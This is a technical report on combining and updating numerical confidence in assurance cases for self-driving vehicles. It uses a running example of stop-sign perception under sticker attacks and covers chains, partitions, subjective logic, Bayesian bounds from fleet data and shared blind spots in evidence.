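Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the best second item of evidence is one that would be surprising after the first, unless the claim is true. In the invented network, after one clean test, a second was 93 per cent likely overall and certain if the vehicle was resistant. The second clean test therefore multiplied confidence by only 1 / 0.93, or 1.08, raising it from 59 to 63 per cent. Before paying for another test, a manufacturer can ask its engineers how surprised they would be by a pass.

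### Contained evidence

Sometimes one item of evidence covers everything that another covers. For instance, the penetration testers may have tried all the attacks in the test suite as well as some of their own. If the testers' work gives 90 per cent confidence and the suite gives 80 per cent, the combined confidence is 90 per cent, because the suite removes no further concerns.

Bloomfield and Rushby see little practical use for this case except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence. That limit is useful for perception because test suites, simulations and penetration tests often draw on the same published attacks. The manufacturer can sensibly start with the maximum and claim more once it has shown which attacks each item of evidence covers that the others do not.

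### Partitions

Engineers may also divide a claim into parts that do not overlap, such as different hazards or operating conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby's example has two hazards. Hazard 1 alone accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30 per cent, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10 per cent. The confidences for these parts are 90, 95 and 80 per cent. The weighted average is:

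0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

The sideclaim is that the parts are separate and together cover everything. If confidence in the sideclaim is 99 per cent, the result is 89.6 per cent.

This calculation is correct if 90 per cent means that the evidence has removed nine-tenths of the concern about hazard 1. The remaining doubt is then 6 per cent from hazard 1, 1.5 per cent from hazard 2 and 2 per cent from everything else, or 9.5 per cent in total. But an assessor could easily take the same figures to be the probabilities that the three subclaims are true. If the parent claim needs all three, its probability can't be higher than that of the least certain one, 80 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of the reliability of multi-component systems, gives this as the general upper limit, however the components depend on one another.

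The stop-sign claim is true only if every part of it is true, because an attacker needs only one kind of attack to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives a probability of 95 per cent to "no sticker works" and 60 per cent to "no poster works". If stickers have a weight of 0.9 because most published attacks use them, and posters have a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is 91.5 per cent. But the probability that neither works is at most 60 per cent. The weights should not come from how often people have used each kind of attack, because an adaptive attacker can switch to posters.

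### Chains

Some subclaims matter only if earlier ones are true. A stored map protects against a hidden stop sign only if the map lists the sign, the vehicle detects that its camera has missed it, and the vehicle then brakes in time. The assessor needs the probability of the first event, of the second given the first, and of the third given both.

Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from Barrett and colleagues' *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). The top claim is that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it must detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. The confidences in these steps are 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which multiply to 21.8 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for the product of confidences, but it doesn't require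 assuming independence, because each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence for the same three numbers.

A defence that works as a chain fails if any one of its parts fails, so the parts should not be treated as separate evidence. If an assessor entered the map, the comparison and the braking into the product of doubts, each would wrongly appear to make up for failures in the others.

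### The formulas they withdrew

In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby offered the product of confidences as the main way to combine subclaims, and the sum of doubts as a more cautious alternative. They no longer recommend either for general use, according to a note they added to their 2024 paper in August 2025.

Both formulas give very low results for large arguments, because every additional claim lowers the total. With 20 independent items of evidence at 95 per cent confidence each, the product is 36 per cent and the sum of doubts leaves zero confidence. The formulas also ignore how the argument is built, since confidence in the top claim depends only on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom. It doesn't matter whether two items support the same claim or different ones, and deleting a whole branch raises the result. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this odd behaviour in 2024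 but hoped assessors would correct for it by judgment.

They still recommend the product for chains, and either formula as an extra check, because a weak subclaim greatly lowers the result of both. The sum of doubts also has an advantage that the note does not mention, which is that it gives the highest figure an assessor can guarantee when every subclaim has to be true and nobody knows how they depend on each other. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that no formula can improve on this figure without further information. It also gives an example in which the guaranteed minimum is zero, with four components that are each 75 per cent reliable. Measuring how components behave together can raise the minimum. In one comparison, it was 0.25 with measurements of pairs and 0.41 with fuller measurements.

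A claim that no attack works becomes less certain with every additional kind of attack the vehicle has to resist, so the low results are not necessarily a fault for such a claim. The newer formulas avoid low results by calculating a different quantity, which suits two tests of one property better than a list of attacks that must all fail.

### When the argument may be wrong

Confidence alone does not show how bad things would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby include this in a formula for overall risk:

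R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is not.

To apply this to the stop-sign claim, let R be the probability that an attacker's best alteration works on any one approach. If the claim is true, this is at most 0.01. If it is false, a cautious assessor would assume the worst and use 1. The results are:

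| Confidence in the claim | Risk if the claim is true | Risk if it is false | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.109 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.060 |
| 99.5% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.015 |

At 90 per cent confidence, more than nine-tenths of the overall risk comes from the possibility that the claim is false, so improving the vehicle's resistance to attacks the manufacturer already knows about would hardly change the total. The table also shows how much wrongly assuming independence can understate the risk. If a manufacturer treats two completely overlapping items of evidence as independent and calculates 99.5 per cent confidence when the right figure is 95 per cent, the overall risk is four times what it reports.

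The calculation doesn't have to treat every false claim as a disaster. The 2020 paper suggests adding a weaker claim that deserves more confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the best alteration works on at most 1 approach in 100, and 99 per cent confident that it works on at most 1 in 10. The overall risk is then at most:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.028

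This is about a quarter of the 0.109 in the table. For perception, evidence for the weaker claim might come from a protection that does not depend on reading the sign, such as a rule that the vehicle slows at every mapped junction. The evidence would also have to cover unfamiliar attacks, or the 99 per cent figure would be no better supported than the 90 per cent figure.

All these figures are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby stressed that the absolute values mean little and are meant for comparison, a warning that Barrett and colleagues repeat. The 2025 formulas are more precise, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that checking soundness first protects the formulas from known counterexamples to other methods. But in the March 2026 version of the report, they still describe the calculation as an additional tool, with indefeasibility and the search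 for defeaters as the main criteria.

### An application to self-driving vehicles

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a system from the British company Wayve. The team, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, wanted a standard way to divide the top claim, that a vehicle is acceptably safe, into smaller claims so that engineers would not overlook part of the argument.

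They divide the claim three times, first into requirements, testing and the period after release, and then into 15 stages, such as planning the tests or handling incidents. The third division splits each stage into its people, machines, methods, materials and organisational environment, and adds a separate argument for each of these five about how its quality was measured. That makes ten subcases per stage and at least 150 in total, so they use spreadsheets to collect the information and plan software to draw the diagrams.

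Chen and colleagues present three parts of the Wayve case, covering the documents and data behind the requirements, the people who do the testing, and the methods used after release. The evidence is mostly about how the company works. For example, the case includes the testers' CVs and a report assessing their qualifications and experience to support the claim that they are suitable.

Security comes in mainly after release. The company monitors vehicles for vulnerabilities and attempted intrusions, analyses threats, and issues security updates. Auditors check the documented methods against ISO/SAE 21434 and a technical specification for automated driving. These activities are sensible, but a successful audit of the threat analysis shows only that the company followed a recognised method, not that the analysis included altered stop signs or that the vehicle would stop at one. The completeness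 that Chen and colleagues aim for has the same limit. Their framework can show that nobody has written a subcase about the testers, but not that the testers have missed a kind of attack.

Wayve's design also makes a claim about perception harder to state. A single neural network turns sensor data into driving, with no separate perception stage to produce a list of objects. A manufacturer of such a system can't claim that perception reports the sign in time, because the system may not produce such a report. It would have to make a claim about behaviour instead, such as that the vehicle stops at the line.

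The framework judges confidence by qualitative criteria, such as whether a document has passed an audit. Chen and colleagues consider these insufficient for complex evidence and leave numerical confidence to future work, apart from a scoring method for training and testing data. Much of that work would be choosing a formula. If an assessor were 99 per cent confident in each of 150 independent subcases, averaging would give 99 per cent confidence in the whole vehicle, multiplying the confidences would give 22 per cent, and adding up the doubts would leave no confidence at all. The right figure depends on whether the vehicle can still be safe when one subcase is wrong, which probably differs between a tester's CV and the threat analysis.

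## Updating confidence from vehicles in service

An assurance case that was sound at launch can become wrong when the manufacturer updates the software, road authorities put up new signs, or researchers publish new attacks. Data from the fleet can reveal such changes, but engineers first have to decide which measurements are relevant to which claims, and how much a bad value should lower their confidence.

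### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false. "The camera misses 1 per cent of signs" is not yet an indicator, because it lacks a threshold for how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

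Suppose a manufacturer claims that the camera reports every mapped stop sign at least 33 metres before the stop line, the distance the vehicle needs to stop. On each approach, the software can compare the camera's reports with the stored map and record a disagreement if the camera has not reported a mapped sign by that point. The cause might be stickers, a parked lorry or the sign's removal, so an engineer has to look at the recording. Koopman (2021) also suggests measuring how often several sensors fail together.

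Some violations can be detected only from the whole fleet's records. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allows for or the start of a trend.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as the disagreements above, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. The paper also points out that a good value doesn't prove the claim, although a bad one refutes it. For example, if the map omits a stop sign and stickers hide it from the camera, the two agree and the indicator stays good.

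### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor might give a claim a probability of 50 per cent because nobody has tested it, or because it held in 500 of 1,000 tests.

Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by letting an assessor leave part of the judgment open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor looks at a blurred image and assigns 0.6 to "stop sign", 0.1 to "another sign" and 0.3 to "one or the other". The belief in a stop sign is 0.6, and its plausibility, one minus the belief in another sign, is 0.9. Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their numbers, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest.

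Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, builds on this idea. An opinion about a claim has four parts:

- belief (b), the support for the claim
- disbelief (d), the support for its negation
- uncertainty (u), the part that the evidence leaves open
- base rate (a), the probability of the claim before there is any evidence, often 0.5

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. With r good observations and s bad ones, the opinion is:

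b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks, and is usually 2 for a yes-or-no question. The expected probability is b + a × u, so the base rate decides how to divide the uncertain part. Here are some invented counts:

| Good | Bad | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
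| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 499 | 499 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For simple counts, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely would give the same values as the last column. Subjective logic also records uncertainty separately and provides rules for combining opinions. Its users often call 1 − u "confidence", but that number also rises when evidence accumulates against the claim.

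### From a disagreement to a changed value

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use these opinions to update an assurance case while the system is running. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect a fixed number of observations, called a window, and turn the good and bad ones into an opinion about the indicator.
2. Merge this with the existing opinion about the claim by cumulative fusion, which amounts to adding up the counts.
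3. If the window contained violations, move some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the indicator's disbelief.

The third step departs from Bayesian updating because Herd and Heinemann want periods without violations to raise belief slowly and any violation to lower it immediately.

To apply this to the stop-sign indicator, suppose that staged tests before launch produced 38 good approaches and no bad ones. In the first window of ten approaches on the road, the camera and the map disagree twice. The indicator's disbelief is 2 / 12, or 0.167. The simplest proportional rule is that the claim loses this fraction of its belief:

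| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| After adding the counts | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| After the penalty | 0.767 | 0.193 | 0.04 | 0.787 |

Two disagreements lower the expected probability by 19 percentage points. Ten approaches without a disagreement would have raised it by half a percentage point, to 0.98.

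### The cone detector

Herd and Heinemann used a driving simulator to test the method on a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before the simulation, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added uncertainty because the test data might not be good enough. The indicator counted a camera frame as bad if the network missed at least half the cones within a set distance. Each window had ten frames.

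In one scene the network missed several cones, probably because some of them hid others. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. A stretch without violations raised belief. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it supplied few observations.

The method reacts as its designers intended, but the belief it produces is hard to interpret. According to the counts, the network finds about 96 per cent of cones. A claim that it finds at least 90 per cent is therefore almost certainly true, and a claim that it finds at least 99 per cent is almost certainly false. The formula gives a belief of 0.956 for both claims, because it measures how often the network succeeded rather than how probable the claim is.

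The size of the penalty also depends on the window length. Suppose only the last of 100 frames is bad, and the update starts from the original opinion without the added uncertainty. The simple proportional rule then reduces belief from 0.956 to 0.877 with ten-frame windows, but only to 0.948 with a single 100-frame window. A manufacturer should therefore fix the window length before seeing any data.

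Herd and Heinemann assume that windows are independent, which is doubtful if a hundred vehicles pass the same altered sign. For dependent evidence, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* recommends averaging the opinions instead of adding the counts, so that repetition does not reduce uncertainty.

### Defeaters as opinions

The penalty comes from an earlier paper by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. To include defeaters in a numerical assessment, they gave each defeater its own opinion and calculated how it changes the opinion about its target. A strongly believed defeater lowers confidence in the target more than a weakly suspected one.

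Their work provides two operators, the refuting challenger and the skeptical challenger. The refuting challenger turns belief into disbelief and suits evidence that the claim is false, such as a missed sign. Judging by its name, the skeptical challenger seems to suit a defeater that undermines the evidence, such as an incomplete test log, where the lost belief should become uncertainty.

Diemert, who co-wrote that paper, has since taken a different approach in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026). He sees subjectivity, false precision and hard-to-interpret results as persistent problems of numerical methods. In his own method, Certus, engineers describe their belief in phrases such as "very high" and can make it depend on the current value of an indicator.

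### The objection from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic for Assurance 2.0. They think such methods may suit the assessment of a single piece of evidence. Higher up in the argument, they object that the methods are used to decide whether the reasoning is sound, weigh objections to it and measure its strength all at once. Assurance 2.0 does these separately, so that a serious objection stops the assessment instead of lowering a score. Bloomfield and Rushby add that researchers have proposed many competing versions of Dempster's rule without settling which is right.

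In the stop-sign example, the claim was that the camera reports every mapped sign in time, but the camera failed to do so twice. Unless the map was wrong, the claim is false, yet the update still gives it an expected probability of 79 per cent.

Herd and Heinemann have a reasonable reply. If a violation can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, months of good operation have no effect on confidence until somebody carries out a review. Fleet managers also have to act before engineers finish investigating. For example, a rise in disbelief could trigger closer human supervision, and auditors could later trace why.

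That is a good reason to use the number as an alarm, but a weaker reason to report it as the probability that a claim is true. A manufacturer can open a defeater for every violation and use subjective logic to decide which to investigate first.

### Zero events in n trials

For rare events such as collisions, most records contain no bad observations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications that after n such operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, if n is greater than 30.

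The rule follows from the probability of a clean record. If each independent trial has a probability p of a bad event, the probability that all n trials go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 approaches without a miss, the upper limit on the probability of a miss is about 1 in 100.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would have had a probability of at most 5 per cent. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95 per cent.

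### Conservative Bayesian inference

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, an automated vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show that it is no worse than those drivers. Manufacturers would like credit for the work they did before road testing, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that a full prior distribution usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can decide the result.

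Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit that no vehicle could beat. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the required rate p. If there have been no failures, this worst prior allows only two possibilities: the rate is exactly ε, or it is just above p. The result is:

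posterior odds = θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to become 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The first needs fewer miles because of the earlier evidence, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) similarly concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving.

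A software update can cancel much of the saving. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive about 19 million more miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to think that the new version meets the goal. A change of surroundings has a similar effect. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context replace only about 120 in the new one.

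Poor records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, enough good operation restores confidence. If the log also records which failure it was, worst-case confidence can fall to zero and stay there, because a sceptic could have believed that an acceptable monitor never fails that way. Assessors can avoid this only by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure.

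### Why neither method carries over to attacks

Both methods need a constant rate and trials that resemble future use. Zhao and colleagues assume that the vehicle and the statistics of its operating conditions don't change, which is a tolerable approximation for ordinary driving but a bad one for attacks.

Vehicles in service may not have faced any attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 10 million approaches to stop signs in a year without a recorded miss. For ordinary approaches, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 1 in 3.3 million. For attacks, n counts only approaches to altered signs. If nobody altered a sign, n is zero and the rule gives no limit. If 1 approach in 100,000 was to an altered sign, n is 100 and the limit is 3 per cent, three times what the stop-sign claim allows. Even this limit applies only to whatever vandals happened to stick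 on the signs, not to the best alteration an adaptive attacker could find.

If a monitor records only a fraction c of successful attacks, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(c × n). With 100 attacked approaches and a monitor that records one success in ten, the limit is 30 per cent. If the attack also deceives the monitor, c is zero and a clean record provides no evidence of resistance. Herd and Heinemann's indicator avoided this problem because the simulator supplied the true position of every cone, but a vehicle on the road has only its own sensors and map.

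The rate can also change suddenly. Once researchers publish an attack that perhaps nobody knew how to carry out before, anyone with a printer may be able to use it, and an alteration that works on one vehicle will probably work on every vehicle with the same software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to outcomes that depend on each other, but miles driven without an attacker still don't test resistance to an attack.

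A year with no recorded attacks may barely raise confidence that a fleet resists attack. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance that somebody tried an attack that works on vulnerable vehicles, and a 50 per cent chance that the monitor would have recorded it. A vulnerable fleet would then have a year with no recorded attacks with probability 0.99. For a resistant fleet, that probability is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Confidence that the fleet is resistant would therefore rise from 50 per cent to no more than 50.3 per cent.

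Separating the data by situation makes this gap visible. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, because a single failure rate rarely suits a neural network. A manufacturer could add "altered sign" as a situation. Without any observations of altered signs, the uncertainty for that situation would stay at 1 however far the fleet drove. But the overall figure in *CUBICS* weights each situation by how likely it is to occur, so altered signs would hardly affect it, even though an attacker can create them at will.

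### What monitoring can establish

Monitoring is much better at exposing wrong assumptions than at confirming resistance to attack. Ordinary driving can show that the map lacks some stop signs, or that the camera and lidar fail together more often than was assumed in the redundancy analysis. A single confirmed laser attack would show that a threat model without lasers is incomplete.

A missed sign with stickers on it is a new defeater. The stop-sign claim allows 1 miss in 100, so one miss does not refute it, but engineers can copy the alteration and test it on a track. If the vehicle then reads the altered sign on all 300 of 300 independent approaches, the 3/n rule puts the alteration's success rate below about 1 per cent in those conditions. The rule is valid here because the engineers repeat a fixed attack and know how many times they tried it.

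They can test the monitor in the same way. If they stage 60 successful attacks of a known kind and the monitor records them all, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of such attacks. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators of how well the other indicators work. For example, if a vehicle drives through a stop sign and no leading indicator gave a warning, the manufacturer needs better indicators.

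Ratiu and colleagues list responses to such findings, ranging from lower speeds and closed areas to grounding the fleet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends treating threats that emerge after deployment as possible defeaters and investigating the most significant first. For vehicle perception, these threats include published attacks that no vehicle in the fleet has yet encountered.

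## Why shared blind spots limit combined confidence

If nobody at a manufacturer has thought of a certain kind of printed alteration, the penetration testers will not try it, and neither the test suite nor the redundancy analysis will cover it. The fleet's monitor may also miss it. All four kinds of evidence can then be favourable even though the claim is false. Even a small chance of such a shared blind spot therefore limits how confident we can be in the claim, however many tests the vehicle passes.

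### A model with one shared blind spot

Suppose that a vehicle for which the claim is true passes every test or analysis. If the claim is false, the vehicle has a flaw. Let b be the probability that this flaw lies in a blind spot that all the items of evidence share, in which case the vehicle passes them all. With probability 1 − b the flaw lies elsewhere, and item i then misses it with probability pᵢ, independently of the other items. Adding the two cases gives:

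P(all pass | claim false) = b + (1 − b) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every item passes, the likelihood ratio is one divided by this sum. Adding items shrinks the product of the p's but does not change b, so the ratio never exceeds 1/b.

The next table uses invented numbers. The prior is 50 per cent, and each item misses a flaw outside the blind spot 20 per cent of the time.

| Items passed | Confidence if b = 0 | If b = 0.1 | If b = 0.3 |
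|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 78.1% | 69.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 88.0% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 90.8% | 76.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.9% | 76.9% |

Without a shared blind spot, four passes leave a doubt of about 1 in 600. If b is 0.1, the doubt is about 1 in 11, and further items of the same kind can raise confidence by only a tenth of a percentage point in total.

An assessor can measure each item correctly and still overstate the combined confidence. With b at 0.1, a single item passes a false claim 28 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). An assessor who knows this figure for all four items and multiplies the likelihood ratios will report 99.4 per cent confidence, but the true doubt is 15 times the 0.6 per cent this implies.

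The ceiling also depends on the prior, because the posterior odds cannot exceed the prior odds divided by b. Raising confidence from 50 to 95 per cent requires b to be below 5.3 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent requires b to be below about 1 per cent. An assessor who starts at 20 per cent needs b below 1.3 per cent to reach 95 per cent. 1/b remains an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of a clean record even if a vehicle that deserves to pass sometimes fails a test, because such failures lower the ratio.

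Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a similar limit for a single line of argument. In their example, 4,603 tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, provided the tests represent real use. If an assessor is only 99 per cent sure that they do, the total doubt rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. More testing can reduce the doubt that comes from having too few tests, but not the doubt about whether the tests represent real use.

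### What another test can add

If b was 0.1 and the claim is false even though the vehicle passed all four items, the flaw lies in the shared blind spot with probability 0.1 / 0.10144, or 98.6 per cent, because the four passes have ruled out almost everything else. Passing a fifth item of the same kind would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01.

A fifth item of evidence that can detect some of the flaws in the blind spot adds much more confidence than another of the usual tests, even if it is otherwise poor. Suppose a team never finds familiar flaws but would find half of those in the blind spot. If the team finds no flaws, confidence rises from 90.8 to 95.1 per cent, which no number of the usual tests could achieve.

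Fixing flaws can also make the problem worse for the next release. When engineers remove the flaws that testers find, the remaining flaws are more likely to be ones those testers cannot find. If the same team tests the new release with the same methods, b is probably higher than before.

### Unanimous results as a warning

Gunn and colleagues arrived at the same formula in cryptography. Many security protocols need large prime numbers, and computers check them with the Rabin-Miller test, which rejects a non-prime at least three times out of four. After k runs, a non-prime should get through with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ for 64 runs. But a random memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. If f is the probability of such an error, the probability that a non-prime gets through is:

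4⁻ᵏ × (1 − f) + f

Here f plays the same role as b. Gunn and colleagues estimate it at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated 2⁻¹²⁸. Running the test again doesn't reduce f, but error-correcting memory does because it acts on the cause that all the runs share.

In their other examples, such as the police line-up and a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy, confidence eventually falls. A laboratory test on the pot's clay is positive for 70 per cent of British samples and 30 per cent of Italian ones. However, one pot in 100 comes from a workshop whose additives make the test positive 90 per cent of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at 95 per cent after five positive tests and falls to 62 per cent after twenty, because ordinary British clay would hardly ever give twenty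 positives in a row and the additives become the better explanation.

In the blind-spot model, confidence rises to a ceiling and stays there. Real perception tests may be more like the pot example, because the stop-sign claim allows for a few misses. Gunn and colleagues conclude that a rule for accepting a hypothesis after enough positive results may also need an upper threshold, beyond which the results are suspiciously good. A manufacturer could set that threshold before testing starts.

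### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have debated for decades whether varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than repeated evidence does. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that it does, other things being equal, which is one reason for wanting four kinds of evidence about a vehicle. But Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail.

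In this model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random answers. In one example, the hypothesis has an initial probability of 50 per cent, each instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20 per cent of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise confidence in the hypothesis to 80 per cent, but one positive report from each of two instruments raises it to only 77 per cent. A random instrument would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the repeated result raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 20 to 76 per cent.

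If tests share a blind spot because none of them includes the dangerous attack, the vehicle passes every time, and repeating the tests doesn't reveal the gap. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changes the model to reflect this by assuming that an unreliable source always gives the same answer. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources always provide more support than one source used twice.

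This version also produces the ceiling of 1/b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source has a 10 per cent chance of passing everything and is otherwise perfect. One pass from it has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises confidence from 50 to 90.9 per cent, and a hundred passes raise it no further. One pass from each of two independent sources of this quality gives a combined ratio of 100, which raises confidence from 50 to 99 per cent.

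Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish using different sources from testing different consequences of the hypothesis. In their comparisons, fully independent sources always did better than a fully shared one, but testing different consequences did not always help. In one example, the source is 75 per cent likely to be reliable, and each consequence occurs 33 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent if it is false. One positive report raises confidence in the hypothesis from 50 to 79 per cent. If the same source then reports a second consequence, confidence falls to 67 per cent, because a biased source is now a more likely explanation than two such rare events.

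Other results depend on how researchers define partial independence. Claveau found that support can fall as two sources become slightly more independent. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of independence is inconsistent and that these counterexamples disappear with a simpler one. The original failures remain. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) introduced a model in which even reliable instruments make random errors, and according to Landes the thesis fails there too. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, replaced exact probabilities with imprecise ones. The thesis then has two versions, one about increasing support and one about reducing uncertainty, and both can fail.

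Claveau and Grenier suggest keeping the thesis as a rule of thumb. For a manufacturer, the useful part is that sources of evidence should have different reasons for being wrong, not just different methods.

Even many separate teams may not be enough to expose a shared blind spot. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physical constants, such as the speed of light, measured over more than a century. Physicists around the world checked each other's work but still overestimated the accuracy of their results.

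### When the attacker chooses

An adaptive attacker creates a further problem, even if the assessor has a sound estimate for every kind of attack. In the earlier example of the partition formula, confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent, with weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, gave an average of 90.5 per cent. Suppose those three confidences are the assessor's confidence that the vehicle resists all stickers, all posters and all other printed material, respectively.

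The average would be the probability that the vehicle resists an attack if the attacker picked a class at random according to the weights. Someone who studies the defences has no reason to choose that way. An attacker who knows only the assessor's figures will choose "other printed material", which leaves 80 per cent confidence.

An attacker who can buy the same model of car and try all three classes needs to find a working attack in only one of them. Confidence is then the probability that the vehicle resists every class, which lies between 65 per cent (100 per cent minus the sum of the doubts) and 80 per cent (the figure for the least certain class). If the classes are independent, it is 68.4 per cent. The average leaves a doubt of only 9.5 per cent, less than half the 20 per cent doubt in the most favourable case.

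The partition formula gives the right answer if its parts are separate possibilities about the vehicle, exactly one of which is true. "The attacker uses stickers" is unsuitable because the attacker can change it. "Stickers are the class this vehicle resists least well" is suitable. A vehicle that resists its weakest class resists them all, so the assessor can add up, over the classes:

P(this class is the weakest) × P(the vehicle resists it, given that it is the weakest)

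Here is an invented example that fits the same three confidences:

| Class | Probability that it is the weakest | Confidence that the vehicle resists it, if it is the weakest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| Posters | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Other printed material | 55% | 70% | 38.5% |

The total is 72 per cent, within the range of 65 to 80. Confidence about stickers is 75 per cent here instead of 90 because learning that stickers are the vehicle's weak point is a reason to lower it. This reading matches how Bloomfield and Rushby define the weights, as shares of the total concern about the claim.

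Averaging also lets a manufacturer raise its combined confidence by splitting a strong claim into several. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway give an example with two subclaims, at 95 and 50 per cent confidence, which average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

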